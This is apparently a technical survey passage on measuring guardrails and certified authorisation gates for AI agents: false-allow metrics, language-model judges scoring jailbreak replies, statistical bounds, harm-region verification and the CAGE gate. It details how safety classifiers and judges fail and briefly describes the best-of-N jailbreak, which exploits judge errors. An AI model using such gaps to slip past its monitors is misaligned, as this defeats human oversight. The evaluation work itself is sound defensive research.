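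- The Jaccard index compares the set of certified allows with the set of inputs that are safe over the whole perturbation set. It divides the number of inputs in both sets by the number in at least one.
- Margin overestimation is the largest value of h(x) − m(x), the smallest η that works for every input.

Four gates for the running policy show how much these measures can differ. Each gate outputs the distance to its own boundary, positive where it allows and negative where it refuses, so each has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Observed scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and ε = 0.10. Every gate disagrees with the policy on 6% of the observed scores.

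| Gate | Accuracy | False-allow rate | Certified false-allow rate | Robust-safe coverage | Jaccard index | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: allows everything below 0.66 | 94% | 9.1% | 10.7% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Strict: allows everything below 0.54 | 94% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 0.88 | none |
| Gap: follows the policy but refuses 0.20 to 0.26 | 94% | 0% | 0% | 48% | 0.48 | none |
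| Island: follows the policy but allows 0.80 to 0.86 | 94% | 9.1% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The lenient gate and the island gate have the same accuracy and false-allow rate, but only the lenient gate produces false certified allows. The island is 0.06 wide and a neighbourhood is 0.20 wide, so the margin test never certifies an allow on the island. An operator who acts only on certified allows can therefore tolerate the island but not the lenient boundary.

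The Jaccard index is a poor measure of safety because it gives false allows and needless refusals equal weight. It is slightly higher for the lenient gate than for the strict one, although one in nine of the lenient gate's certified allows is false. If f is the certified false-allow rate and r is the coverage, the index equals 1/(1/(1 − f) + 1/r − 1). When f is zero, the index equals r, so it adds no information beyond f and r.

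The certified false-allow rate depends on which inputs arrive. If most observed scores fell between 0.50 and 0.56, nearly all of the lenient gate's certified allows would be false. Margin overestimation doesn't depend on traffic, so it is the better basis for a guarantee against someone who chooses the inputs. But relying on it can be too cautious. The island gate's overestimate of 0.03 never leads to a false certified allow, so adding 0.03 to its required margin would cut its coverage to 94% for no benefit.

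The most informative pair of metrics is the certified false-allow rate and robust-safe coverage, and Delattre and colleagues report both. A gate that certifies nothing makes no certified false allows, but it also has zero coverage.

### Average agreement and the worst point

A low disagreement rate does not guarantee a low certified false-allow rate. In the table, a 6% disagreement led to a certified false-allow rate of at most 10.7%, but the rate can be much higher with less disagreement. Suppose the policy also forbids scores from 0.300 to 0.301, because a faulty upstream system returns them when data are missing. A gate with the score 0.60 − x matches the policy except in this range, so its accuracy is 99.9%. It certifies allows at observed scores below 0.50. Every observed score from 0.200 to 0.401 has a forbidden score within 0.10 of it, so about 40% of the certified allows are false.

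A forbidden strip of width w adds only w to the average error, but it makes every certified allow within ε of the strip false, which covers a range of width w + 2ε. As the strip narrows, the average error approaches zero, while the range of false certified allows approaches a width of 2ε. The strip is also easy to miss in testing. If it contains one record in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 records will include none from it about 37% of the time.

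In some cases, no amount of sampling can distinguish two rules. Gourdeau and colleagues consider records made of bits, where one rule returns the first bit and the other returns the second. These two bits are always equal in the data, so the rules agree on every sampled record, but changing only one of the bits makes them disagree. For any gate a learner produces, the exact-in-the-ball risks against the two rules add up to at least 1, so the risk is one half or more against at least one of them.

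Business records can easily have this structure. Suppose a policy requires a verified identity, and every past customer with a verified identity also had a verified address. A gate can learn to read the address field instead and still pass every test. If a caching fault then changes one of the two fields, the gate's decision will violate the policy.

The problem grows with the number of fields. Gourdeau and colleagues cite a result that when inputs are n independent random bits, an adversary who can change a number of bits proportional to √n can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%. This happens wherever the errors lie, because in many dimensions most inputs are close to any set that contains 1% of them. With 100 bits, about 12 changes are enough. Real fields are not independent random bits, so the exact number does not carry over, but a test error of 1% is not reassuring if we expect several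 fields to be wrong at once.

Average agreement between the gate and the rule can bound their disagreement at the worst input only if we also know something else, such as a limit on how much each can change between two tested inputs. Proofs of agreement that do not use sampling rely on this kind of structure.

### What each form of specification lets an evaluator check

An executable specification can give a verdict on the whole neighbourhood. Suppose a rule allows a record x when w·x ≤ b, where w lists the weights of the numerical fields. Within an ℓ2 distance of ε, the left side can rise by at most ε‖w‖₂, when the change points in the direction of w. The rule therefore allows the whole neighbourhood exactly when

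w·x + ε‖w‖₂ ≤ b

Delattre and colleagues use this test for each constraint and each variant of the record. An evaluator can use it to determine without sampling whether a certified allow is false.

Code with more complicated arithmetic may have no such formula, but an evaluator can still search the neighbourhood for a forbidden record. Finding one proves that the allow is false. Because the search can miss forbidden records, the measured rate of false allows is a lower bound. Gourdeau and colleagues note that an evaluator can settle the question by running the rule on every possible input when there are finitely many, but that real-valued fields give infinitely many inputs to check.

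Labelled examples usually cover only the centre of each neighbourhood. Measured with those labels alone, the lenient gate's certified false-allow rate would be zero, although the true rate is 10.7%. Evaluators can collect more labels at altered inputs, as Tramèr and colleagues did, but the result then depends on how well they search for alterations that change the label. In that study, at the same radius, a program's alterations changed the label people gave for 37% of the digits, and hand edits changed it for 88%.

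Labels also contain mistakes, especially near the boundary, where they matter most. Viewers agreed unanimously on the labels of 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, but for some of the altered digits no label reached 70% agreement. Automatic labels can be worse. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that the algorithm earlier researchers used to generate such images did not label them correctly, and uses human labels instead.

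Even a small share of wrong labels hides a low error rate. Suppose 0.1% of a gate's decisions to allow are wrong, and 2% of the labels are wrong. The evaluator will measure an error rate of about 2.1%, and nearly all of the apparent errors will be mistakes in the labels. To measure a rate of 0.1%, the evaluator has to re-examine every apparent error and a sample of the apparent successes.

Someone has to interpret a written description of harm before it can be used to judge particular cases. Kezins and colleagues replace the description with a region built from examples of harm, and measure how well that region captures new examples. Most evaluators use human or automated judges, and the reliability of those judges limits what the evaluators can learn about the classifier.

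### Language models as judges

Evaluators often ask a language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Developers usually validate such a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ratings on a fixed test set, where agreement is high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this agreement holds when attackers elicit the replies. The study ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. People then rated 6,642 of the replies that a judge called StrongREJECT had flagged, on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful.

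Only 1,437 of the flagged replies, or 22%, were harmful by this standard. (The paper says 22% were harmless, but by its own counts 22% were harmful.) Four other judges then classified a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Their average accuracy was between 50% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Moving the threshold did not help much. For replies from Llama-3.1-8B, the probability that the JailJudge model scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

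Using several judges does not solve the problem either. For several requests, the judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the people. When all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the remaining judge was right as little as 17% of the time, so their mistakes have common causes.

These errors changed the ranking of the attacks. One of them, best-of-N, tries many random variations of a request and keeps the reply that a judge scores as most harmful, which gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, it was the most successful attack by the judge's count but the least successful after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms.

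The study's sample contains only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. It leaves out the plain refusals that most judges would classify correctly, so the results do not show that judges are useless on ordinary text. All four judges date from 2024, and newer models may do better. Different definitions of harm are unlikely to explain StrongREJECT's false alarms. The people counted dangerous instructions as harmful even if they would not work, and this broad definition should have made false alarms less common. Judges may make similar errors when they are used to measure a guardrail, because the replies that get past a good guardrail are also likely to be hard cases.

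A judge this weak cannot measure a gate's error rate, even with unlimited data. Suppose a judge is wrong with probability e on harmful and harmless replies alike. If a share p of the allowed replies is harmful, the judge flags a share

q = e + (1 − 2e)p

With e = 0.45, q ranges from 45% when no reply is harmful to 55% when every reply is. An error of one percentage point in q or e shifts the estimate of p by about ten points. Schwinn and colleagues offer a subset of 41 requests on which the judges' average accuracy is 70%. On this subset, the same error shifts the estimate by about 2.5 points, which is still far too much for a gate that should fail only once in a thousand allow decisions. The subset also consists of the requests that are easiest to judge, so a gate's result on it is weak evidence of how it performs on the hard ones.

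People therefore have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts on replies from the same gate under the same attacks. The sample has to include replies that the judge passed, because any false allows it missed would be among them. Schwinn and colleagues checked their outside labellers in this way and found 95% agreement on 90 assignments. With so few assignments, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 89%.

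### What zero errors show

A careful evaluation of a good gate often finds no false certified allows at all. How much this shows depends on the number of certified allows that the evaluator checked. If the true rate is p and the n allows are independent, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The bound is the value at which it equals 5%:

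p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for zero errors. It is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Many programs instead report the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives about 3.7/n.

The Wilson bound comes from a normal approximation. It asks which true rate p would put the observed rate exactly z standard errors away, with z = 1.96 for 95%. When the observed rate is zero, the equation is p² = z²p(1 − p)/n, and the solution is

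p = z²/(n + z²) ≈ 3.84/(n + 3.84)

| Certified allows checked, no errors | Rule of three | Clopper–Pearson, one-sided | Clopper–Pearson, two-sided | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12.5% | 11.7% | 14.2% | 13.8% |
| 170 | 1.76% | 1.75% | 2.15% | 2.21% |
| 300 | 1.00% | 0.99% | 1.22% | 1.26% |
| 3,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.123% | 0.128% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.010% | 0.012% | 0.013% |

The results differ much less between methods than between rows. To claim an error rate below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 certified allows without an error by the rule of three, or about 38,000 by the Wilson bound.

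The denominator is the number of certified allows, not the number of test records. If a gate certifies 6% of 1,000 test records, there are 60 certified allows, and the Wilson bound is 6.0%. Dividing by all 1,000 records would give 0.4%, which bounds the rate among all records rather than among certified allows. At the same certification rate, an evaluator would need half a million records to get 30,000 certified allows. Delattre and colleagues report a Wilson bound of 2.2% for a gate they tested on 800 records per domain, which corresponds to about 170 certified allows. They state the denominator for each zero they audited. One setting had only eight certified allows and a bound of 32%.

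These formulas also assume that the evaluator did not tune the gate on the test records. An evaluator who raises the required margin until no errors remain needs fresh records to get a valid bound, because this procedure always ends with zero errors. Testing several retrained copies of a gate on the same records does not multiply the sample size, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

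The bound covers only errors that the reference labels or judges can detect. If they detect a share s of the false allows, finding zero errors among n checked allows gives a bound of about 3/(sn), so a judge that misses half of the false allows doubles the bound. The share s is zero for the lenient gate when labels are available only at the observed score. An evaluator could then check 30,000 of the gate's certified allows, find no errors, and report an error rate below 1 in 10,000, even though about one in nine of those allows is false.

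## Specifications built from examples of harm

Kezins and colleagues build a specification for a text gate from a collection of harmful prompts. They draw a region around the prompts and require the classifier to flag every point inside it. This requirement covers infinitely many points beyond the collected prompts, but whether it covers new harmful prompts depends on how well the region matches harm.

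They draw the region in the classifier's internal representation, where they need not count changed tokens. Their classifiers have two parts. A transformer, called the backbone, turns the prompt into a vector x of d numbers, the last hidden state. The classification head then computes

z = w·x + b and f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights and b is a fixed number. The classifier flags the prompt when f(x) > τ. Because f rises with z, this happens exactly when z > ln(τ/(1 − τ)), so verifying the head means checking a linear function. Kezins and colleagues leave the backbone unverified because bounds carried through many attention layers become too loose to be useful.

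### The worst corner of a box

A box gives each coordinate xᵢ a range from lᵢ to uᵢ. The coordinates vary independently within the box, so the lowest z comes from minimising each term wᵢxᵢ separately. A term with a positive weight is smallest at lᵢ, and one with a negative weight is smallest at uᵢ. The minimum is therefore

z_min = b + Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

If the score at this corner exceeds τ, the classifier flags every point in the box. Otherwise, the corner is a counterexample. The check is exact and takes one pass through the d coordinates.

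Suppose three harmful prompts have the hidden states (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The head has w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and τ = 0.5, so it flags a prompt when z is positive. It flags all three, with z = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The smallest box around the three states runs from 1 to 3 on both axes. Its worst corner is (1, 3), where z = 2 − 3 − 0.5 = −1.5 and the score is 0.18. The check reports a counterexample, although no prompt lies near that corner.

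Kezins and colleagues reduce this empty space by rotating the axes to match the directions in which the prompts vary most. They rotate w in the same way, which leaves w·x unchanged, so the rotation introduces no error. In the example, the rotated box shrinks to the line segment from (1, 1) to (3, 3). The lowest z is then 0.5, and the check succeeds. Real prompts never line up this neatly, so some empty corners remain. In a second version, the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups similar prompts, and each group gets its own box.

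### The Gaussian alternative

Instead of a box, an evaluator can fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the harmful hidden states. Let component c have weight π_c, mean μ_c and covariance matrix S_c. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is also Gaussian, so within this component z has mean w·μ_c + b and variance wᵀS_c w. The share of the modelled probability that the classifier flags is

P = Σ_c π_c [1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − w·μ_c − b) / √(wᵀS_c w))]

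With the same head and a single Gaussian centred at (2, 2), with variance 1 on each axis and a correlation of 0.9, z has mean 1.5 and variance 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 = 1.4, so P is about 0.90. Leaving the correlation out of the model raises the variance of z to 5 and lowers P to 0.75, although the head and the prompts are unchanged. This matters because estimating all the correlations takes far more prompts than there are coordinates, and Kezins and colleagues had to leave the correlations out for their largest classifier.

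### How well the regions match harm

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers on AEGIS 2.0, a dataset of safety labels. They started from BERT and GPT-2, which are small older language models, and from Llama-3.1-8B. The regions came from ToxiGen, a different dataset that contains machine-generated hate speech. To test the regions, they built them from 9,900 harmful records and checked them on another 100 harmful and 100 benign ones. They used all 10,000 harmful records for the final verification.

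This design involves two separate kinds of fidelity: how well the region matches harm, and how well the classifier matches the region. Kezins and colleagues measure the first by recall, the share of new harmful prompts that fall inside the region, and by precision, which they define as the share of benign prompts that fall outside it.

| Classifier | Region | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
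| GPT-2 | One box | 83% | 56% |
| GPT-2 | Several boxes | about 61% | about 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One box | 23% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Several boxes | at most 28% | about 64% |

For BERT, several boxes gave a precision near 100% but a lower recall than one box.

These figures limit what any certificate could have proved. If Llama's single box had passed, the proof would have covered fewer than a quarter of the new harmful prompts. By the stated definition of precision, GPT-2's box contained 44 of the 100 benign prompts. A classifier can pass only by flagging everything in the box, so a certificate for GPT-2 would have proved that the classifier wrongly flags those 44 prompts. Precision usually means the harmful share of the prompts inside the box. If the figures follow that definition, the box contained about 65 benign prompts.

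Kezins and colleagues attribute Llama's low recall to a widely dispersed representation of harm, but the number of coordinates may explain much of the low recall. On any one coordinate, a new prompt from the same source falls outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones with probability 2/9,901. Llama's hidden state has 4,096 coordinates. If they varied independently, a new prompt would fall within the range on all of them only 44% of the time. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 coordinates, which gives 86%, close to its measured recall of 83%. Fitting the axes to the same 9,900 prompts tightens the box, which probably lowers Llama's recall below 44%.

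### Why every box contained a counterexample

Kezins and colleagues verified each classifier at two thresholds. The optimal threshold gives the best balance between catching harmful prompts and allowing benign ones, on a test set of 100 of each. The pessimistic threshold is the lowest score that any harmful prompt in that set received. For all three classifiers, every box configuration contained a counterexample at both thresholds.

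| Classifier | Optimal threshold | Pessimistic threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful prompts | Classifier's recall at the optimal threshold | Mixture value, optimal | Mixture value, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 86% | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 85% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

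An obvious objection is that the boxes are too large and the counterexamples lie in corners that contain no real prompts. Kezins and colleagues reply that several of the prompts they used to build the boxes, including a list of sexist stereotypes, already scored far below the thresholds. This does show that the classifiers miss real harmful prompts.

But it also means that, for a single box, the outcome was certain before verification began. The box contains every prompt used to draw it, so one prompt below the threshold guarantees a counterexample. Running the classifier on the 10,000 prompts finds these failures and supplies their text, but nobody can decode the corner of a box into a prompt. The case of several boxes is less clear because HDBSCAN can leave isolated prompts out of every group. The lowest-scoring prompts may therefore lie outside all the boxes, and the counterexamples could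 still come from corners that contain no prompts.

A more general problem with a linear head is that verifying the convex hull of the prompts (the smallest convex region that contains them all) gives the same answer as testing the prompts themselves. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the prompts, so its z is the same weighted average of their z values and cannot be lower than the lowest of them. The classifier therefore flags the whole hull exactly when it flags every prompt.

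A box contains the hull and adds only space outside it, and the box's worst corner can lie very far out. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates independently contributes to z a value drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The standard deviation of z is then about 37, but the worst corner lies 4,096 below the mean, or 111 standard deviations. Even a classifier that flagged every harmful prompt by a wide margin would probably fail this check. A counterexample also may not be a mistake, since the boxes contain benign prompts that the classifier should pass.

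The low scores also show that the pessimistic threshold guarantees little. The perfect recall that Kezins and colleagues attribute to it is guaranteed only for the 100 harmful prompts used to set it. By the rule of three, finding no misses among 100 prompts is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, or 300 of the 10,000.

### What the mixture value measures

Kezins and colleagues present the mixture values as certified coverage. At the optimal threshold, the values are 0.90 for GPT-2, 0.80 for Llama and 0.55 for BERT. Each is a share of the probability in a fitted model, which may differ from the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags. On the 100 harmful test prompts, the order is different, with Llama first at 100% and GPT-2 last at 85%.

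Llama's gap is too large to be due to chance. If 20% of harmful prompts scored below 0.80, the probability that 100 random ones would all score at least 0.80 is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about two in ten billion. Setting the threshold at the lowest of those scores doesn't change this, because the lowest score would almost never be that high. Unless the test prompts were unusually easy, the mixture fits Llama's scores poorly. The missing correlations are a likely cause, since correlations changed the value from 0.90 to 0.75 in the two-dimensional example.

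BERT's mixture has a single component with all correlations included, so its certificate depends only on the mean and variance of z across the harmful prompts. This makes the certificate a normal approximation to the distribution of their scores. Counting how many of the 10,000 prompts score above the threshold would have been simpler and needed no model. Kezins and colleagues interpret the fall from 1.00 to 0.55 as a collapse in BERT's coverage. In terms of z, the threshold moves from −1.90 to −0.08. The tail formula places the modelled mean close to zero, so the certified value at the second threshold has to be near one half. The 1.00 is also rounded, because at least one harmful prompt scored 0.070, below the pessimistic threshold of 0.13.

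### Harm that the region leaves out

The backbone that places the prompts is part of the classifier under test. If it places a harmful prompt written in unfamiliar slang among harmless prompts, that prompt lies outside the region, and the head can let it through without violating the certificate. Unless that prompt is among the examples, the method therefore cannot detect that the model represents it as harmless, which is the failure that matters most for a guardrail.

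A useless backbone could make verification easier. Suppose it maps every text to the same vector and the head flags that vector. The region around the harmful prompts is then a single point, verification succeeds, and the region's recall is 100%. The problem shows up only in the region's precision, which is zero. Each classifier also has its own region, so the values 0.55 and 0.90 don't measure BERT and GPT-2 against a common rule.

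Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they verify only the head, that their certificates don't cover kinds of harm missing from the examples, such as privacy violations or help with self-harm, and that boxes fit poorly in many dimensions. They suggest that non-convex regions could fit more tightly, but without the closed-form check. The backbone's mistakes would still affect tighter regions.

### Earlier regions around sentences

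The rotated boxes come from *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023), a tool for verifying small networks that classify sentence embeddings. Its example is a filter that recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, a question that proposed laws would require the chatbot to answer honestly. The filter is not linear, so the worst-corner formula does not apply and ANTONIO uses general verifiers instead. ANTONIO can also shrink a box until it excludes every known sentence of the other class, and it can draw a separate box around each sentence and its rewordings.

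In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) measured how many regions a verifier could prove and how many reworded sentences those regions contained. The results here are for questions about a chatbot's identity, with an ordinarily trained network and an incomplete verifier.

| Region | Reworded sentences inside | Regions verified |
|---|---|---|
| Small cube around each sentence | 1.95% | 88.67% |
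| Cube ten times as wide | 38.47% | 0% |
| Box around each sentence and its rewordings | 47.67% | 1.80% |
| One box around all the sentences, shrunk | 50.91% | 0% |

The small cubes are easy to verify mainly because they contain almost nothing but the original sentence. A single box for the whole class fails, as Kezins and colleagues found two years later. Boxes around rewordings are a reasonable compromise. When Casadio and colleagues trained the network on the worst points in these boxes and used a complete verifier, the share verified rose from 1.80% to 45.12%. For a similar filter that recognises medical questions, the best result was 88.41%. The coverage figures are inflated, however, because the test sentences were rewordings of the same sentences used to draw the boxes.

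A verified box can contain sentences of the wrong class. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to reword "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and got "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. If a verified box contains the new sentence, the filter provably gives it the wrong label. Casadio and colleagues consider this error tolerable when the filter only makes a chatbot more cautious. But if a region verified as safe contained a dangerous sentence, the filter would provably let it through.

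More recent work still uses boxes, but how well they match meaning remains unsettled. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) both include safeNLP, a benchmark of boxes around reworded sentences in a 30-dimensional embedding space. Entrants must prove that a network gives every point in a box the same label, so a better result means a stronger verifier but not necessarily a better specification.

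Verification could add most to ordinary testing when a classifier has a non-linear head, because a point between several high-scoring prompts can then score low. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trains such a head on the last hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B, and a verifier would have to search the head's 4,096-dimensional input space. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead bounds the probability that a language model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. A classifier labels which replies are harmful, so the bound reflects actual harm only as well as those labels do.

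## An authorisation gate measured against its policy

For structured records, an evaluator can often run the specification instead of drawing a region around examples. Delattre and colleagues did this in July 2026 to measure certified gates against executable policies. The gate CAGE allows an action only if it is safe for every record within one category change and a numerical distance of 0.10 of the original. They first scale amounts, delays and scores to comparable ranges so that the same distance limit can be used for all of them.

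The gate decides after the tool has returned its record. Many permission systems decide earlier, from the proposed tool call alone, but the same action can be safe for one record and unsafe for another. In each of three domains (finance, computer system monitoring, and security operations), Delattre and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of records that shared an action. In 43% to 46% of the pairs, the policy allowed the action for one record and refused it for the other. A classifier that was not given the record was wrong 28% to 33% of the time, and one that was given it was wrong less than 1% of the time. The exact rates depend on how they generated the records.

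### Separate certificates do not combine

In the main example, a record states that a credit check produced a risk score of 0.46, and the agent proposes to approve a transaction. The policy allows approval for scores up to 0.60 from a credit check, but only up to 0.52 from a sanctions screen. The source tag may be wrong, and the score may be off by up to 0.10.

A designer might certify the numbers and the categories separately. With the source fixed as a credit check, the score can rise to 0.56, which is below 0.60. With the score fixed at 0.46, the source can change to a sanctions screen, and 0.46 is below 0.52. Both certificates are correct, but neither covers the case in which both fields are wrong:

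| Source | Score 0.46 | Score 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit check, limit 0.60 | allowed | allowed |
| Sanctions screen, limit 0.52 | allowed | refused |

The numerical certificate covers the first row, and the categorical certificate covers the first column. The true record may be in the remaining cell, which neither certificate covers.

This one example proves that separate certificates do not combine. The general version also gives the range of scores at which they fail. Let q be the looser limit and q − Δ the stricter one. A score x passes both separate checks but fails the joint one when three conditions hold:

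x + ε ≤ q (safe for every score within ε, with the observed source)
x ≤ q − Δ (safe for the other source, at the observed score)
x + ε > q − Δ (unsafe when both change)

Together they require

q − Δ − ε < x ≤ min(q − ε, q − Δ)

The length of this interval is Δ or ε, whichever is smaller. It is non-empty whenever the two limits differ and the score can be wrong. In the example, it contains the scores above 0.42 and up to 0.50.

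The number of records in the interval depends on the traffic. Delattre and colleagues varied Δ on about 295,000 card transactions, with ε fixed at 0.10. The share of affected records rose from 1.1% at Δ = 0.02 to 4.0% at Δ = 0.15 and was still 4.0% at Δ = 0.30, as the formula predicts. Because they chose the limits, the experiment confirms the geometry but doesn't measure how often real systems have the problem.

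They also ran simulated agents whose approvals took effect, with 300 episodes for each combination of domain and attack. On records from this interval, agents behind a gate with two separate certificates committed unsafe actions in 100% of the finance episodes and 40% of the monitoring episodes, the same rates as with no gate. With the joint check, the agents committed none.

Before CAGE, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) built joint certificates for categories and numbers in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*. Their models add up many small rules, each of which compares one field with one threshold. Because the output is a sum over fields, the team could find the most damage each categorical field could do, add the largest of these, and calculate the effect of random noise on the numerical fields exactly, without sampling. CAGE works with gates of any form, but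 it has to check every categorical variant, which is practical only when there are few. Delattre and colleagues say their certification techniques are established, and claim the authorisation problem, the non-combination theorem and the measurements as new.

### Three ways to check a variant

CAGE lists every variant of the record with at most one category changed and checks the numerical neighbourhood of each. It allows the action only if all of them pass. Together, these neighbourhoods make up the whole perturbation set, so the check covers every combination of errors in it. For the record with a score of 0.46, the credit-check variant passes and the sanctions variant fails, so the case goes to a person.

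CAGE offers three methods for the numerical check:

- CAGE-Exact evaluates the policy at the worst point of each neighbourhood. It works for rules made of linear thresholds, reads them from the policy's source code, and refuses policies that contain anything else.
- CAGE-Lip trains a network with orthogonal layers on labelled records and applies the margin test with a Lipschitz constant of 1.
- CAGE-RS smooths an ordinary network with noise of σ = 0.10, usually with 2,000 noisy copies per variant, and requires a guaranteed allow share of at least 90%.

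Only CAGE-Exact is policy-certified, because the inequality it proves is the policy's rule. The other two prove that a learned score stays above a threshold, and the policy was used only to label the training records.

CAGE-Exact still depends on reading the policy correctly. Delattre and colleagues compared it with a separate policy engine on 200,000 records under 200 policies and found no disagreement. CAGE-Exact also rejected all 20 test policies that were not made of linear thresholds.

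Delattre and colleagues also tested the learned gates against executable policies, which made it possible to measure most of the error rates that follow.

### Results against executable policies

In the most direct comparison, the policy engine Open Policy Agent labelled records in the three domains. Delattre and colleagues trained each gate three times and tested it on 800 records per domain, including many near the policy's boundary. False allows here are counted over the whole perturbation set.

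| Gate | False-allow rate | Robust-safe coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engine, observed record only | 30% | |
| Uncertified network, observed record only | 23% | |
| CAGE-Exact | 0% | 100% |
| CAGE-Lip | 0%, with a 95% bound of 2.2% | about 65% |
| CAGE-RS, 800 noisy copies | 0% | about 1.6% |

The policy engine is always correct about the observed record, but it does not check neighbouring records. CAGE-Lip agreed with the policy on only about 91% of the observed records, no better than the uncertified network, yet none of the allow decisions it certified was unsafe. The margin test probably kept those decisions away from the boundary, where most of the disagreements are likely to be.

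CAGE-RS has such low coverage because, with 800 copies, it can allow a record only if almost every copy is allowed, as the running example showed. In another comparison on labels from the same engine, its coverage rose from 13% to 19% with 2,000 copies to 23% to 32% with 10,000. The robust-safe records it allowed were on average 0.378 away from the nearest unsafe record, and those it refused were 0.189 away. The distance required in theory at these settings is 0.228, which is between the two averages.

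CAGE-Lip did worse in a test with 10,000 records based on IEEE-CIS, a public collection of online card payments. For 6,032 of these records, the policy allowed the action as observed but forbade it somewhere in the perturbation set, so a sound gate has to hold all of them back. CAGE-Exact and CAGE-RS held them all back, but CAGE-Lip allowed 1.5% of them, and 8.2% of all its certified allows were unsafe. Both percentages seem to describe the same mistakes, about 90 records, which would mean that CAGE-Lip certified roughly 1,100 allows in total.

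The preprint's main results summary shows no certified false allows in any setting, but for IEEE-CIS it includes only the smoothed gate. The 8.2% appears in a separate table, where a note attributes it to the base gate's fidelity.

Delattre and colleagues also tried language models as gates on the 6,032 records. A model with 32 billion parameters allowed 92% of them when given only the observed record. When they described the perturbation set and asked for the worst case, it allowed 44% on average, but the rate ranged from 0% to 100% across three rewordings of the same instruction. The models tested were fairly small. A stronger model could probably work through the variants correctly, but it would be doing the same arithmetic as CAGE-Exact more slowly.

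### Why the results are compatible

A third experiment applied complete verification to the gates trained on the policy engine's labels, which took about 1.7 seconds per record.

| Method | Coverage: finance, monitoring, security | Certified false-allow rate |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE-Lip | 32%, 35%, 37% | 0% in all three |
| CAGE-RS, 10,000 noisy copies | 32%, 33%, 34% | 0% in all three |
| Complete verification | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 0.85% |

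It may seem odd that a more exact method produced more errors. A variation on the running example shows how this happens. The policy allows scores up to 0.60, and now suppose the trained gate is

h(x) = 0.25 × (0.62 − x)

The gate's boundary is 0.02 too high and its slope is 0.25, but the operator knows only that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The margin test therefore requires h(x) > 0.10, which certifies scores below 0.22. The policy permits the whole perturbation set for scores up to 0.50, so coverage is 44%, with no false allows. Complete verification checks whether h stays positive up to x + 0.10, which certifies scores below 0.52. Coverage rises to 100%, but the allows certified between 0.50 and 0.52, about 4% of all certified allows, are false.

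The gate's boundary is wrong by the same amount in both cases. The margin test happened to certify only inputs far enough from the boundary that the error did not matter. Complete verification also certified inputs closer to the boundary, which exposed the gate's errors in the security domain, where the rule combines several fields.

Delattre and colleagues conclude that the learned margin limits coverage. The gate allowed every point in the neighbourhood of every robust-safe record, but for about two thirds of these records its score was too low to pass the margin test. A score that starts at or below 0.10 and stays positive throughout a neighbourhood of radius 0.10 must fall more slowly than a Lipschitz constant of 1 permits. The network is therefore flatter than necessary, and better training might recover some of the missing coverage without complete verification.

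On the card payments, the slack was not enough. The gate gave scores above 0.10 to records within 0.10 of an unsafe one, so it overestimated their distance from the policy's boundary. This gate was a different network, trained on different data for a different policy, and the 2.2% bound applies only to the gates and records of the first test.

The 8.2% also depends on the mix of records in that test, about 60% of which were safe as observed but unsafe somewhere nearby. On ordinary traffic from the same source, CAGE-Exact certifies 57% of all decisions, so at most 43% can be safe as observed but unsafe nearby. The rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower than 8.2%, though nobody has measured it.

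### Fraud labels as the policy

Learned gates are meant for cases where no executable policy exists. To imitate such a case, Delattre and colleagues used the fraud labels in the IEEE-CIS dataset as the policy. *Fraud Dataset Benchmark and Applications* (2022) reports that the data came from the payment company Vesta and include 590,540 labelled transactions, all made without the card present. According to *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026), 20,663 of them, or 3.5%, are fraudulent.

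Because these labels don't cover neighbouring records, the evaluation perturbs known fraudulent transactions within the permitted set and counts how many the gate allows. The gate in this test had an AUC of about 0.72, meaning that it rated a random fraudulent transaction as riskier than a random legitimate one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

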